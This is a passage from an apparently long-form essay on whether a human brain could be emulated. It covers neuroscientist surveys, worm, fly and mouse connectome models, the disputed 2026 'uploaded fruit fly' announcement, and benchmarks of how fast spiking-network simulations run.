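A critic can answer that computers have scale separation because engineers designed each circuit so that small changes in voltage would not affect its logic. Brains evolved without that design goal and could have come to rely on any molecular effect that happened to help. Dendrites, the branches on which neurons receive most of their inputs, seem to be an example. They combine signals in ways that point-neuron models can't reproduce, so these models may be too simple for an emulation.

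But brain cells replace most of their proteins within days or weeks, while memories can last for decades. A memory therefore can't depend on particular molecules staying where they are, although it might depend on a pattern that the cell keeps rebuilding. This makes level 10 unlikely to be necessary, but it doesn't settle which of levels 4 to 9 is needed.

One finding suggests that the wiring may not hold all the information a scan would need to capture. When hippocampal neurons get cold, many of their dendritic spines disappear, and when the neurons warm up again, the spines return in the same places. Something other than the spines apparently stores their locations, and a scan that recorded only the spines might miss it.

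Sandberg and Bostrom propose an experiment that would show how much detail is needed to emulate a small piece of brain. Researchers would build the most detailed model they could, then simplify it step by step until its behaviour noticeably changed.

### What neuroscientists expect

Between August and October 2024, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists. Of these, 33 had published on engrams, the physical traces of memories, and 279 had contributed to a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. About 230 answered every required question.

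In a survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 70.5 per cent of neuroscientists agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses, rather than in molecular details. Fewer (45.6 per cent) thought it possible in principle to read even one non-trivial memory, such as the route through a maze, from a static snapshot of a whole brain, and 32.1 per cent disagreed. The snapshot in the question included the states of individual biomolecules, far more detail than an electron microscope records. Asked what else might be needed to read memories, 46.5 per cent chose recordings of changing neural activity.

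Other questions asked for probabilities, on the assumption that preservation had gone perfectly.

| What might be possible | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Decoding at least some long-term memories from the preserved brain | 41% |
| Emulating an animal, including its long-term memories, with recordings only from other members of its species | 40% |
| The same, with detailed recordings from that animal's own brain cells | 62% |

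Answers about decoding clustered around 10 per cent and 75 per cent, which the median does not show. The 40 per cent figure is more relevant to human emulation than the 62 per cent figure, because nobody expects to record every neuron in a living human brain. The median respondent gave a human emulation a 10 per cent chance by 2075 and a 50 per cent chance by 2125.

Only 12.1 per cent of the engram researchers and 7.3 per cent of the conference group who were invited took part. One of the survey's authors works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which has an interest in the answer, although the invitations said only that the survey was about the neuroscience of memory. The engram researchers' median estimate for decoding was 30 per cent, against 50 per cent for the conference group, but too few of them took part to rule out chance as the reason for the difference.

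People who work on preserving human bodies for possible revival are somewhat more confident about the brain's wiring. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) asked this group about the same statement on connections and synapses, and 17 of the 21 who gave a standard answer agreed. But four respondents said that no measurement of a preserved brain could convince them that it still held the person's identity and memories.

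Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019) reviewed the evidence in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* and found that the great majority of studies support a role for synapses in long-term memory storage, but that conclusive evidence is still lacking. Reading a memory from a map of synapses would be much stronger evidence than any survey. In December 2025, five experts were still discussing the obstacles to doing so in *Can neuroscientists decode memories solely from a map of synaptic connections?* (Middlebrooks, 2025).

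### Small errors that grow

Another objection is that even if the scan were very good, chaos would make the copy diverge from the original. If the difference between them doubled every 20 milliseconds, an error of one part in a trillion would grow as large as the activity itself in about 40 doublings, or 0.8 seconds. Making the scan a thousand times more precise would add only ten doublings, or 0.2 seconds. These figures are invented but not absurd, and if they were right, no scan could make a copy match the original for as long as it takes to say a sentence.

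Even the original brain would not repeat its behavior exactly, because synapses release transmitter partly at random. If someone could return a mathematician to exactly the same state and give her the same problem, she might start with a different approach. So an emulation needs to produce the approaches she might take, about as often as she would take them. Similarly, weather forecasts fail after a couple of weeks, yet a climate model can still be right about how often it rains in April.

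This reply works for errors in the brain's momentary state. Errors in its lasting properties are more serious, because they change what the person is likely to do. They can matter even when each one is smaller than the brain's own noise. Suppose a neuron receives signals from 1,000 synapses at once, each contributing 1 unit on average and varying randomly by about 0.5. The random variations mostly cancel, so the total is 1,000 give or take 16. If the scan makes every synapse 3 per cent too weak, each error is much smaller than the noise at that synapse, but the total falls by 30, almost twice its normal variation.

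Living neurons partly correct for such shifts by adjusting their synapses to keep their firing near its usual rate. An emulation with the right rules for adjusting synapses would do the same. Without those rules, a small error in the same direction everywhere could do more harm than large random errors.

### A brain without a body

In the comments under his post, Myers added that nobody could understand the brain in isolation from hormones, the senses and the rest of the body. He thought that even a perfect emulation would be a brain in a sensory deprivation tank. One reader compared a perfect scan to a single frame from a very long film, because so much of what makes a person comes from continuing contact with the world.

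Sandberg and Bostrom's design avoids this with a simulated body and surroundings, or a robot body. They cite evidence that people deprived of sensation or movement develop intellectual and perceptual problems within days. For the simulated version, they estimate about 10^14 operations a second for the muscles and several times that for a convincing environment. Together these are less than a thousandth of the computation needed for a level 4 brain. The body's chemistry involves perhaps 2,500 small molecules, most of which change no faster than once a second.

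Some of what a person has learned lies outside the brain. The spinal cord has about 13.5 million neurons, some of which change with learning. An emulation with somebody else's spinal cord might need months of practice to stand and walk, like a patient recovering from a spinal injury. Scanning the person's own cord would avoid this with little extra work.

The comparison with a film also leaves out how the past affects the present. Yesterday's conversation can influence a mathematician today only through traces in her brain and body, or through things in the world such as her notes and her colleagues' memories. A good enough scan would capture the traces in her brain. The emulation could also have her notes and talk to her colleagues, although this would be harder to arrange if it ran much faster than a human brain.

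Intellectual work also seems to need less of the body than walking does. Stephen Hawking kept doing theoretical physics for decades after he had lost almost all movement. He still had his senses and hormones, and his brain had developed in a healthy body, so his case doesn't show that a brain could do without a body from the start. But an emulation would copy an adult brain that had already developed in a body.

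In *Appendix K*, Bess makes a different claim, about consciousness rather than performance. He thinks human consciousness is inseparable from a human body and social life, so an emulation without them might be conscious, but not in a recognisably human way.

### Copying an exceptional mind

An emulation of a generic human would be enough to show that ordinary human performance is computable. Its makers could fill gaps in one scan with typical values from other brains, and the emulation would still have a normal person's capacity to learn. But if they were copying an exceptional person, filling gaps this way could remove the ability they wanted to copy.

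Software that interprets a scan has to guess wherever the images are damaged or ambiguous, and the natural guess is whatever most brains have in that place. Each guess makes the copy a little more average, and Sandberg and Bostrom warn that departures from the usual pattern may be especially important in copying a person. At the 2007 workshop, the neuroscientist John Fiala thought that capturing an individual would take at least level 4, while others said level 5, which needs 10,000 times as much processing.

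Nobody knows which features of a brain make someone an outstanding mathematician. If the cause is something general, such as an unusually large working memory, a fairly rough copy might preserve it. But at least part of exceptional skill is learned and specific. In 1973 the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon found that a chess master could recall positions from real games far better than a beginner, but had almost no advantage when the pieces were placed at random. The master had memorized many patterns from real games, and a copy would need those memories.

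Small losses could also have large effects on long tasks. Suppose a proof takes 1,000 steps, and the original mathematician goes wrong on one step in a thousand. She completes the proof without a mistake 37 per cent of the time. A copy that goes wrong on three steps in a thousand would seem just as good in conversation, but would complete the proof without a mistake only 5 per cent of the time. Mathematicians check their work, which reduces the gap, but the copy would be worse at checking too.

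Some evidence suggests that brains tolerate more damage than this. McKenzie and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers cut whole branches off neurons in the visual cortex, destroying thousands of synapses, and the neurons still responded to lines at the same angles as before. Some dendritic spines also appear and disappear within days, yet exceptional people remain exceptional, so their abilities must survive at least that much random disturbance. But drugs can impair thinking by slightly altering one type of receptor throughout the brain, and a scan that misjudged a type of receptor in every synapse would introduce the same kind of change.

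Researchers would struggle to tell whether the copy had kept the exceptional part. Current scanning methods destroy the brain, so they would have to test the mathematician beforehand and give the emulation similar problems. Tests could show that it was still very good at the kinds of problem she solved every week. But her best theorems might have come years apart, so an emulation that produced nothing comparable in its first year might be a poor copy or might be having an ordinary year.

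## What worm, fly and mouse models have shown

Researchers cannot yet test whether a scan captures enough of a person, but they can test this in smaller animals. They have complete wiring diagrams of the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly, and they can compare a model's predictions with what living worms and flies do. If wiring were enough, a model built from it should behave like the animal with little help from other data. Wiring predicts surprisingly well which neurons take part in a simple behaviour, but it predicts much less about how strongly or when they respond. Nobody has yet shown that a model of any animal is a faithful emulation.

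### Mapping is ahead of recording

The cost of reconstructing a neuron and its synapses has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Researchers now have about ten worm connectomes, one of a female fly's brain, and one of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. They have also imaged several whole brains of larval zebrafish, each with about 100,000 neurons, but are still correcting the tracing. In mice, the largest densely mapped piece of brain is a cubic millimetre, about 0.2 per cent of the whole. At $100 a neuron, a human connectome would cost $8.6 trillion.

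Recording a living brain is harder. The usual method for large numbers of cells is calcium imaging, which uses a protein that glows more brightly when a neuron is active. Researchers have used it to record about 80 per cent of the larval zebrafish brain, half of the worm's neurons, and around a million neurons in the mouse, or 1 per cent of its brain. But it often takes only 1 to 30 images a second, which is too slow to detect individual spikes in many neurons. Electrodes are fast enough, but they record a few thousand neurons at most. Nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once with single-cell detail.

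Zanichelli and colleagues expect this gap to last. Technicians can take years to image dead tissue, but they must record a living animal's neural activity as it happens.

### Forty years with the worm's wiring

John White and colleagues published the worm's wiring diagram in 1986, after about 15 years of work. They traced the neurons by hand across printed micrographs. The diagram contained about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections from neurons to muscles, and 600 gap junctions, which pass current directly between neurons. Forty years later, no one has produced a validated emulation of the worm, which looks like a bad sign for emulating a human.

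The worm is hard to model because its wiring diagram leaves out how strongly one neuron affects another and how each responds to its inputs. Computing power isn't the obstacle, since an ordinary home computer can run a model of 302 neurons. Most worm neurons don't appear to spike. Their voltage rises and falls smoothly, so a modeller has to know the shape of each response and can't treat the neurons as simple switches with a threshold. Electrode measurements exist for only a small subset of the worm's ion channels.

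OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, filled many of these gaps with values from other species. Its simulated worm can crawl. But in the version its developers described in 2018, signals passed only from the nervous system to the body, so the worm couldn't react to anything it touched or smelled.

Recordings of ordinary activity don't necessarily supply the missing values. Suppose neurons A and B always become active together, and neuron C's voltage rises by 2 millivolts in response. A might cause the whole rise, B might cause it, or each might cause half. All of these models fit the recording perfectly, but they predict different responses to A alone, so an experimenter has to activate A without B to tell which is right.

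In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head while imaging the activity of the others, and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring. One reason is that neurons also release neuropeptides, which are neuromodulators that can act on cells the neuron has no synapse with. The worm has over 300 neuropeptides, and some act within seconds. Researchers have identified 461 neuropeptide-receptor pairs, but Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation of the worm that included neuropeptides.

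This is the clearest evidence that a wiring diagram alone is not enough. It is weaker evidence against scanning in general, because a scan that also recorded which neurons make which neuropeptides and receptors could capture part of what the diagram misses. The worm also relies especially heavily on signals that bypass synapses, so a model that ignores them might work better for another animal.

The wiring also differs between worms. Their neurons touch in largely the same places, but up to 40 or 50 per cent of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same sex and age. Since all of these worms crawl and feed, those behaviours can't depend on one exact set of connections. But a modeller who combines one worm's wiring with another's recordings may still build a model that matches neither worm.

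The most complete recent model is BAAIWorm, which Mengdi Zhao and colleagues published in 2024. It represents 136 of the worm's neurons in detail, with 14 types of ion channel, and connects them to a simulated body that has 96 muscles and sends sensory signals back. The simulated worm zigzags towards a chemical attractant as a real one does, and it moves forward less well if the modellers delete its synapses or gap junctions.

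The team checked five of the model's neurons against electrode recordings and inferred the settings of the rest by grouping similar neurons. They then searched for synaptic properties that would reproduce the activity seen in living worms. The match is therefore partly a result of the fitting and isn't an independent test of the wiring. The model also includes fewer than half of the worm's neurons, well short of the 90 per cent that Zanichelli and colleagues require of a "whole brain".

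Quilee Simeon and colleagues instead left out biological detail. They trained artificial neural networks on calcium recordings from 284 worms, then used the networks to predict how a recording would continue. The best networks stayed accurate for about 20 to 30 steps of 0.7 seconds each. The team estimated that predicting 180 steps, or about two minutes, would require recordings from about 8,400 worms. Even a network that could do this would be a simulation rather than an emulation.

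### What wiring predicts in a fly

The fruit fly has given a more encouraging result. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled 127,400 neurons of the adult brain as point neurons joined by about 50 million synapses. In outline, when neuron i spikes, it changes the voltage of each neuron j that it connects to by

$$\Delta u_j = s_i \, n_{ij} \, W$$

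Here n_ij is the number of synapses from i to j, and W is the effect of one synapse. The sign s_i is +1 if neuron i excites other neurons and −1 if it inhibits them. Both the synapse counts and the signs came from electron microscope images, because software can predict a neuron's transmitter from the appearance of its synapses. The team adjusted only W and took every other setting from earlier studies of flies.

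A fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment of the tube. When the team made the model's sugar-tasting neurons fire 100 times a second, MN9 fired in every simulation. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 simulations. The result therefore depended on the fly's actual wiring, not just on the network's size and general type.

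The team then tested 106 types of neuron from the fly's feeding region. They activated each type in the model at 50 spikes a second to see whether MN9 fired. They also used light to activate the same type in living flies and watched whether the proboscis lifted.

| | Proboscis lifted | Proboscis did not lift |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted movement | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no movement | 4 | 91 |

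The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent, but a model that always predicted no movement would have scored 87 per cent, because most types do not move the proboscis. The top row is more impressive, because ten of the eleven types that the model predicted would move the proboscis really do. Eleven types picked at random would include only one or two of the 14 that move it.

But the test measures only whether a neuron fires at all. Shiu and colleagues warn that the model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate. At the higher setting of 200 spikes a second, the model wrongly predicted movement for five more types.

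Some of the fly model's mistakes have identifiable causes. Neurons of a type called Phantom make living flies extend the proboscis, but they don't have this effect in the model. Phantom appears to work by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron, which frees the feeding circuit from inhibition. In the model, every neuron is silent until something excites it, so there is no inhibition to remove. The model also missed the role of a type called Usnea. When the team blocked an enzyme needed to make neuropeptides, only in Usnea neurons, the flies behaved as if those neurons had been switched off. This suggests that Usnea works partly through neuropeptides, which also caused problems in modelling the worm.

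The model did predict that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e, whose role in feeding was unknown, would discourage feeding except when the sugar was strong, and living flies behaved that way. It also identified the small circuit that makes flies groom their antennae.

These successes are good evidence that a scan can identify the paths signals take from the senses to the muscles. But feeding and grooming are close to reflexes. The model has no spontaneous activity and can't learn, so it provides little evidence about whether wiring would be enough for a task that requires an animal to remember something or change its approach.

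### Models fitted to a task

Researchers can fill gaps in a scan by training a model to do the circuit's task. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built 50 models of the fly's visual motion system, covering 64 cell types. They used the connectome to fix which cells connect to which, then trained the unknown settings until the models could detect movement in short films. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* reports that the activity of the model neurons agreed almost entirely with the results of 26 studies of living flies. The models also identified T4 and T5, the two groups of cells already known as the fly's motion detectors.

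This result is striking because the training rewarded good vision, not resemblance to recordings. It suggests that wiring and a task together can narrow down settings that neither would determine alone. The method works well for something all flies do in much the same way. It would be riskier for emulating a particular mathematician, because training would fill in the unmeasured settings with any values that solved the problems, and those might not be hers.

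Timothy Currier and Thomas Clandinin at Stanford University got less encouraging results when they recorded from a part of the fly visual system with at least 100 cell types. Models based on wiring often correctly predicted whether a cell preferred light or dark spots. But they tended to treat large neurons as responding to a large part of the visual field, which wasn't the case in living flies. Cell types that shared some of their connections often responded differently. Clandinin thinks such models can roughly describe what a brain region does but are unreliable for individual cell types.

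The neuroscientist Eve Marder points out that the fly connectome doesn't include electrical synapses, so it may miss many parallel routes through the same circuit. Researchers at the Janelia Research Campus are developing markers to find these synapses. Benjamin Cowley, of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, has found that the more closely he holds his models to the connectome, the harder they are to train to match a fly's behaviour. One likely reason is that the connectome has errors and gaps, and a model held closely to it can't adjust enough in training to compensate for them.

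### The "uploaded" fruit fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, announced that it had gone much further. One of its founders, Alex Wissner-Gross, posted a video of a virtual fly walking through a sandpit, grooming itself and feeding, next to a display of flickering neurons. On 8 March its chief executive called the fly "a real uploaded animal" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026). The posts drew millions of views.

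Michael Andregg listed four ingredients: the graph of connections, connection strengths estimated from synapse counts, a map of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and the simple point-neuron model. The 2024 brain model used the same four. Its first author, Philip Shiu, now works at Eon. Andregg claimed "91% behavior accuracy" for the result and took this as a sign that the brain's architecture holds most of the information. He cautioned that nobody had scanned the fly's body, so Eon couldn't trace the motor neurons to its muscles, and that the fly couldn't form long-term memories.

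Two days later, Eon Systems published a fuller account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). Every 15 milliseconds, the program works out what the virtual fly is touching or tasting and activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model. It then runs the brain model for 15 milliseconds and reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands out of the brain. One sets the walking speed, two control steering, and others start grooming or feeding. The program passes these commands to a virtual body called NeuroMechFly and moves the body for 15 milliseconds.

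The brain model could make the body go forward or turn left, but NeuroMechFly's existing controllers, trained to imitate the walking of real flies, coordinated the six legs. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn the brain's commands into leg movements, and Eon's model contained none of them. Eon's engineers also chose by hand how much a given level of neural activity should change the body's speed or direction. The visual neurons that flickered in the video came from Lappalainen's model, and Eon called them "somewhat 'decorative'" because they had little effect on what the simulated fly did. The company wrote that nobody should yet treat its results as proof that structure alone is enough to recover the fly's behaviour.

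An announcement reproduced in Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload* was much less careful. It attributed the fly's behaviours to "the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics". It also credited the earlier brain model with predicting motor behaviour at 95 per cent accuracy, which matches the 101 correct predictions out of 106.

Andregg didn't explain what he had measured to get the 91 per cent figure, and it doesn't appear in Eon's technical account. It may come from tests of the 2024 brain model, whose predictions were more than 90 per cent accurate. If so, it is the accuracy of yes-or-no predictions by a brain model without a body, not a measure of how closely the fly in the video behaved like a real one.

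The criticism came quickly, some of it from Eon's own advisers. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, wrote that Eon had ignored his most important advice, which was not to claim an upload without "damn good evidence". Hayworth has long advocated preserving brains for future uploading, but he thinks researchers still lack a catalogue of how each type of neuron and synapse in the fly behaves, and that completing one could take decades.

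The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, argues in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that a body that can already walk will turn almost any signal, even the output of a random number generator, into something that looks like behaviour. The virtual world was also so simple that there may have been only one sensible thing for the fly to do at each moment. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that the video would look much the same if the brain were replaced with a three-line script: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk forward.

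Other scientists wanted basic documentation. Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard Medical School, told The Verge in *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026) that Eon should have compared its fly with real data on clearly defined measures. He added, "Also, the fly does not fly." Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University complained that the model lacked neurotransmitters and connection strengths. That criticism is slightly unfair because Eon used estimates of both, though nobody had measured them directly.

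Andregg stood by his claim, conceding that the fly wasn't a perfect replica but arguing that uploading comes in levels. Preserving Hope replies that on this definition the 2024 brain model was already a partial upload before Eon gave it a body, and that any other model using real wiring would be one too. Shiu said in The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* that the system was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

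Eon connected a brain-sized network to a body and kept the two running together, which is useful engineering. That doesn't show whether the wiring contributed anything to the video, but a fairly simple experiment would help to settle the question. In 2024, Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connections and found that the sugar response almost disappeared. Eon could do the same with the embodied fly and see whether it still found its food. Srinivas Turaga, who leads a group at Janelia, said that Eon hadn't published enough detail for anyone to know whether its model was more accurate than a random network.

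### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

Within weeks of the announcement, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) at the University of Washington showed in *The digital sphinx* that a convincing walk can prove little. They used the connectome of a worm, which has no legs, to control a virtual fly.

The team gave the 302 worm neurons smoothly varying activity and fixed connections based on synapse counts. The fly's body had 148 sensors that reported the position and movement of its legs and trunk. The team connected these at random to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, regardless of whether a neuron normally detects touch or a chemical. They trained an artificial neural network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the 42 actuators in the fly's legs. They used deep reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, and rewarded the network for matching the joint movements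 of real flies.

The result walked realistically, with the right joint angles and leg coordination, but it wasn't an emulation of either animal. Brunton and colleagues conclude that a model can reproduce behaviour faithfully without being faithful to the biology. All the learning occurred in the network between the worm model and the legs, and they think a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm model just as well.

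They didn't test that last claim. The journal eLife published the study with its reviews in August 2026. The journal's editors called the evidence for the main point solid, but one reviewer asked for the obvious controls, such as shuffling the worm's connections or replacing them with a random network. Another noted that crawling and walking are both rhythmic, so the worm's circuit might have supplied a useful rhythm, but Brunton and colleagues attribute the rhythm in the worm neurons to feedback from the stepping legs. Without the controls, it is hard to say how much the worm's circuit contributed.

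Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a virtual fly, built by Turaga's group, that walks, flies and steers by sight under the control of a trained artificial network. That network contained no connectome, so realistic fly movement is not by itself evidence that a connectome is working properly.

The skill of walking lies outside the connectome in both the sphinx and Eon's system, although the two differ in design. Eon's system linked a few brain neurons by hand to ready-made controllers. Shiu's 2024 experiments avoided this problem because he and his colleagues read the motor neuron's activity directly from the brain model and tested the effect of scrambling the wiring.

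The danger to the emulation argument is greatest at step 3, the claim that a scan can capture what the computation needs. Suppose engineers scanned a mathematician, added a large trained network to fill in what the scan had missed, and got a system that proved theorems. The system would show that a computer can prove theorems, but its skill might have come entirely from the added network. Nobody could tell from the theorems alone whether the scan had captured any of the mathematician's skill.

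The same confusion returned in September 2026, after the release of the male fly's connectome. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) describes a wave of online videos in which the connectome seemed to play computer games or control a robot. The maker of one demonstration, in which a fly played a rhythm game, said he had trained the system so heavily on one song that it couldn't play others, and that it made little use of visual input. Mineault enjoyed the projects as stunts but wrote that "we have not uploaded flies". He found that most of the projects whose code he could examine didn't run a full loop from sensation to movement.

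### Mouse cortex

Mammals present the same problem on a much larger scale. In the MICrONS project, researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the visual cortex of a mouse while it watched videos. They then mapped a cubic millimetre of the same tissue, which contained about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. This is the best combined record of structure and activity from a single mammal so far, although people have corrected the tracing of only a small fraction of the neurons.

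The map shows patterns of connection that a coarser scan would miss. In one part, containing 1,188 excitatory and 164 inhibitory neurons and more than 70,000 synapses, different types of inhibitory cell tended to connect with different types of excitatory cell. A model that connected these cells at random would send signals along the wrong routes, even if it had the right average number of synapses.

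A related team trained an artificial network on recordings from several mice and found that it could predict how neurons would respond to new videos and to other kinds of image. It predicts activity far better than any model built from mouse wiring, but it too is only a simulation. In models that do represent individual cortical cells in detail, most of the wiring is still inferred from statistical rules. A cubic millimetre of cortex also can't run as an independent circuit, because many of its inputs come from neurons outside it. No one has yet carried out a mammalian counterpart to Shiu and colleagues' test on 106 cell types.

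### Missing data and missing tests

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that a lack of data now limits brain models more fundamentally than a lack of computing power does. Recordings and a connectome from the same individual are very rare, and where both exist, the connectome usually lacks molecular labels. Most models leave out neuromodulators. The team scored published models of several species from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions. No model scored well on all ten, and some features were missing from every model.

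Researchers also disagree on how to test a model. The first standard benchmarks measure how well a model predicts an animal's future neural activity from its past activity and connectome. Zanichelli and colleagues want tests that also cover behaviour in a body and responses to controlled interference, such as switching off a chosen neuron. Carboncopies would add a check on whether the model's internal activity matches the animal's, including when the animal is doing nothing in particular.

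Brunton and colleagues knew from the start that their sphinx model was nonsense. One of its reviewers asked whether they could have told from the trained model if it was meaningful, had they used a fly's connectome and connected the senses correctly. There is currently no agreed way to tell, though scrambling the wiring would be a sensible start.

Zanichelli and colleagues propose starting with worms, larval zebrafish and flies and working up to mammals. Their plan depends on collecting data on wiring, molecules and activity from the same individuals. A 2023 proposal to measure how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs would take thousands of hours of experiments. The plan is weakest at the step from small animals to mammals, because the worm's neurons, whose signals vary smoothly, are a poor guide to a human cortex, and a rule that works in a fly may need substantial correction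 before it works in a mouse. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

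## How fast a brain model can run

Step 4 of the emulation argument requires a computer that runs a model of a whole human brain faster than the brain runs. Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison of components makes this look easy, since transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Signals also travel more than a million times faster in a cable than in the fastest axons. They move at about 200 million metres a second in a cable, two-thirds of the speed of light, and at about 120 metres a second in those axons.

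Researchers have timed many brain models, and none comes close to those ratios. The record on the field's standard benchmark is 22.7 times real time, for a network with about a millionth as many neurons as a human brain.

### What a computer does in a tenth of a millisecond

The ratios compare one transistor with one neuron, but a computer needs many operations to calculate what a neuron does in even a short moment. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) reports the record run, which used four Graphcore chips that tick 1.85 billion times a second. The model advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, so a second of brain time takes 10,000 steps. If the chips could finish a step at every tick, the speed-up factor would be 185,000. The actual factor was 22.7, so each step took 4.4 microseconds,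 or about 8,000 ticks.

In each step, the chips carry out four tasks:

1. **Update.** Each processor core works out the new voltages of its own neurons and notes which of them have spiked.
2. **Collect.** Groups of cores gather the numbers of the spiking neurons into short lists.
3. **Exchange.** The cores send these lists to one another.
4. **Deliver.** Each core looks up the synapses of every neuron on the lists it receives. It adds the strength of each synapse to the input that the target neuron will get after the right delay.

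Delivering spikes takes the most time and updating the neurons takes the least, although the comparison of components covers only the updating. A neuron in this model sends spikes to 3,880 others on average, and their data are scattered through memory, so the chips mostly look up data and do little arithmetic.

Looking up data in memory is even slower on ordinary processors. In *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* ("sub-realtime" here means faster than real time), Kurth, Senk and colleagues (2021) ran the same model on a server with 128 cores. In one arrangement, the simulation suddenly slowed down when they went from 32 cores to 33, at which point two cores had to share a cache, the small, fast memory that saves a processor from fetching data from further away. Graphcore's chips avoid this problem by giving every core its own memory, which the core can read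 in six ticks.

The busiest thread also limits the speed of the whole simulation, because no core can continue until that thread has finished. Schöfmann and colleagues divided the work among 35,328 parallel threads. They estimate that a thread processes an average of 2.7 synapses per step, but that the busiest one processes about 18.

The clock time that each step takes therefore determines the speed-up factor, S:

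$$S = \frac{\Delta t}{T_{\text{step}}} = \frac{100\ \text{microseconds}}{4.4\ \text{microseconds}} \approx 22.7$$

To reach a factor of 1,000 with the same step, the chips would have to do all four tasks in 0.1 microseconds, or 185 ticks.

### A square millimetre of cortex

The benchmark is the cortical microcircuit, a model of the cortex under about one square millimetre of its surface. It has 77,169 point neurons and roughly 300 million synapses. Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann designed it, using data from rats and cats to set the probability of a connection between each pair of cell types. The computer then picks the individual connections at random, so no animal has exactly this wiring, and the network performs no task. Many teams have run the same model, which lets them compare speeds and check that their networks fire in statistically similar ways.

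In 2018 the best supercomputer and graphics-processor versions still ran two to three times slower than real time. A version on SpiNNaker, a machine that the University of Manchester designed for passing large numbers of tiny messages, ran 20 times slower than real time. In *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware*, Rhodes, Peres and colleagues (2019) used the same type of chip to simulate 10 seconds of brain activity in 10 seconds. They got this twentyfold improvement by assigning different tasks to different groups of cores.

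Rhodes and colleagues also required the machine to keep up at every step, not just on average. This is harder because the network's activity comes in waves. In one short stretch, an average step produced about 25 spikes, but the peaks reached 55 from excitatory neurons and 38 from inhibitory ones. A model that controls a robot body has to keep up during the peaks, or its commands will arrive late. Their simulation kept up continuously for 12 hours.

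Schöfmann and colleagues list the main results since then. They and most others in the field report the inverse of the speed-up factor, so the table shows converted values. A synaptic event is the arrival of one spike at one synapse.

| Year | Hardware | Speed-up factor | Energy per synaptic event (nanojoules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 12 supercomputer nodes | 0.41 | 9,940 |
| 2018 | One graphics processor (Tesla V100) | 0.55 | 470 |
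| 2019 | SpiNNaker | 1.0 | 601 |
| 2021 | Two ordinary servers | 1.9 | 480 |
| 2023 | One graphics processor (RTX 4090) | 3.7 | 74 |
| 2023 | neuroAIx, 35 boards of reconfigurable chips | 20 | 48 |
| 2026 | Four Graphcore chips | 22.7 | 13 |

The energy figures are only roughly comparable, because some teams measured the chips alone and others included memory and other parts of the boards.

The speed rose about 55-fold in eight years, but nearly all of that increase had come by 2023. The neuroAIx team built its own system, which has a special unit for routing spikes and is laborious to adapt to a different model. Schöfmann and colleagues ran the model only about 11 per cent faster, but they used chips that anyone could buy and software that takes seconds to change. They describe a factor of 100 as the goal of researchers in the field.

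Adding more Graphcore chips doesn't help reach that goal. When the team spread the same network over eight chips instead of four, the factor fell from 22.7 to 15.6 at best. Each chip had less to compute, but the spikes had to travel further, and for such a small network the extra travel time exceeded the computing time saved. The team couldn't shorten the distances by using fewer than four chips, because the network wouldn't have fit in memory.

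### A fly brain runs fast when it is quiet

The fly brain model that Shiu and colleagues published in 2024 has limited faithfulness, but it has been used to test a different kind of hardware. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) loaded all of the model's roughly 140,000 neurons onto 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips. These chips are neuromorphic, meaning their design imitates some features of a nervous system. Each small core holds some neurons and their synapses, and sends a message only when one of those neurons spikes.

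The team repeated the experiment in which about 20 sugar-sensing neurons set off activity in the feeding circuit. Simulating one second of brain time took 54 milliseconds with steps of 0.1 milliseconds, or about 19 times real-time speed, and 12 milliseconds with steps of 1 millisecond, or about 81 times real-time speed. A widely used simulator on conventional hardware took 4.4 seconds.

But only about 0.3 per cent of the neurons fired during this experiment, so the chips had few messages to send. Wang and colleagues then made every neuron fire at a chosen background rate, with these results:

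| Average spikes per neuron per second | Speed-up factor, 0.1 ms steps | Speed-up factor, 1 ms steps |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.1 (sugar experiment) | 19 | 81 |
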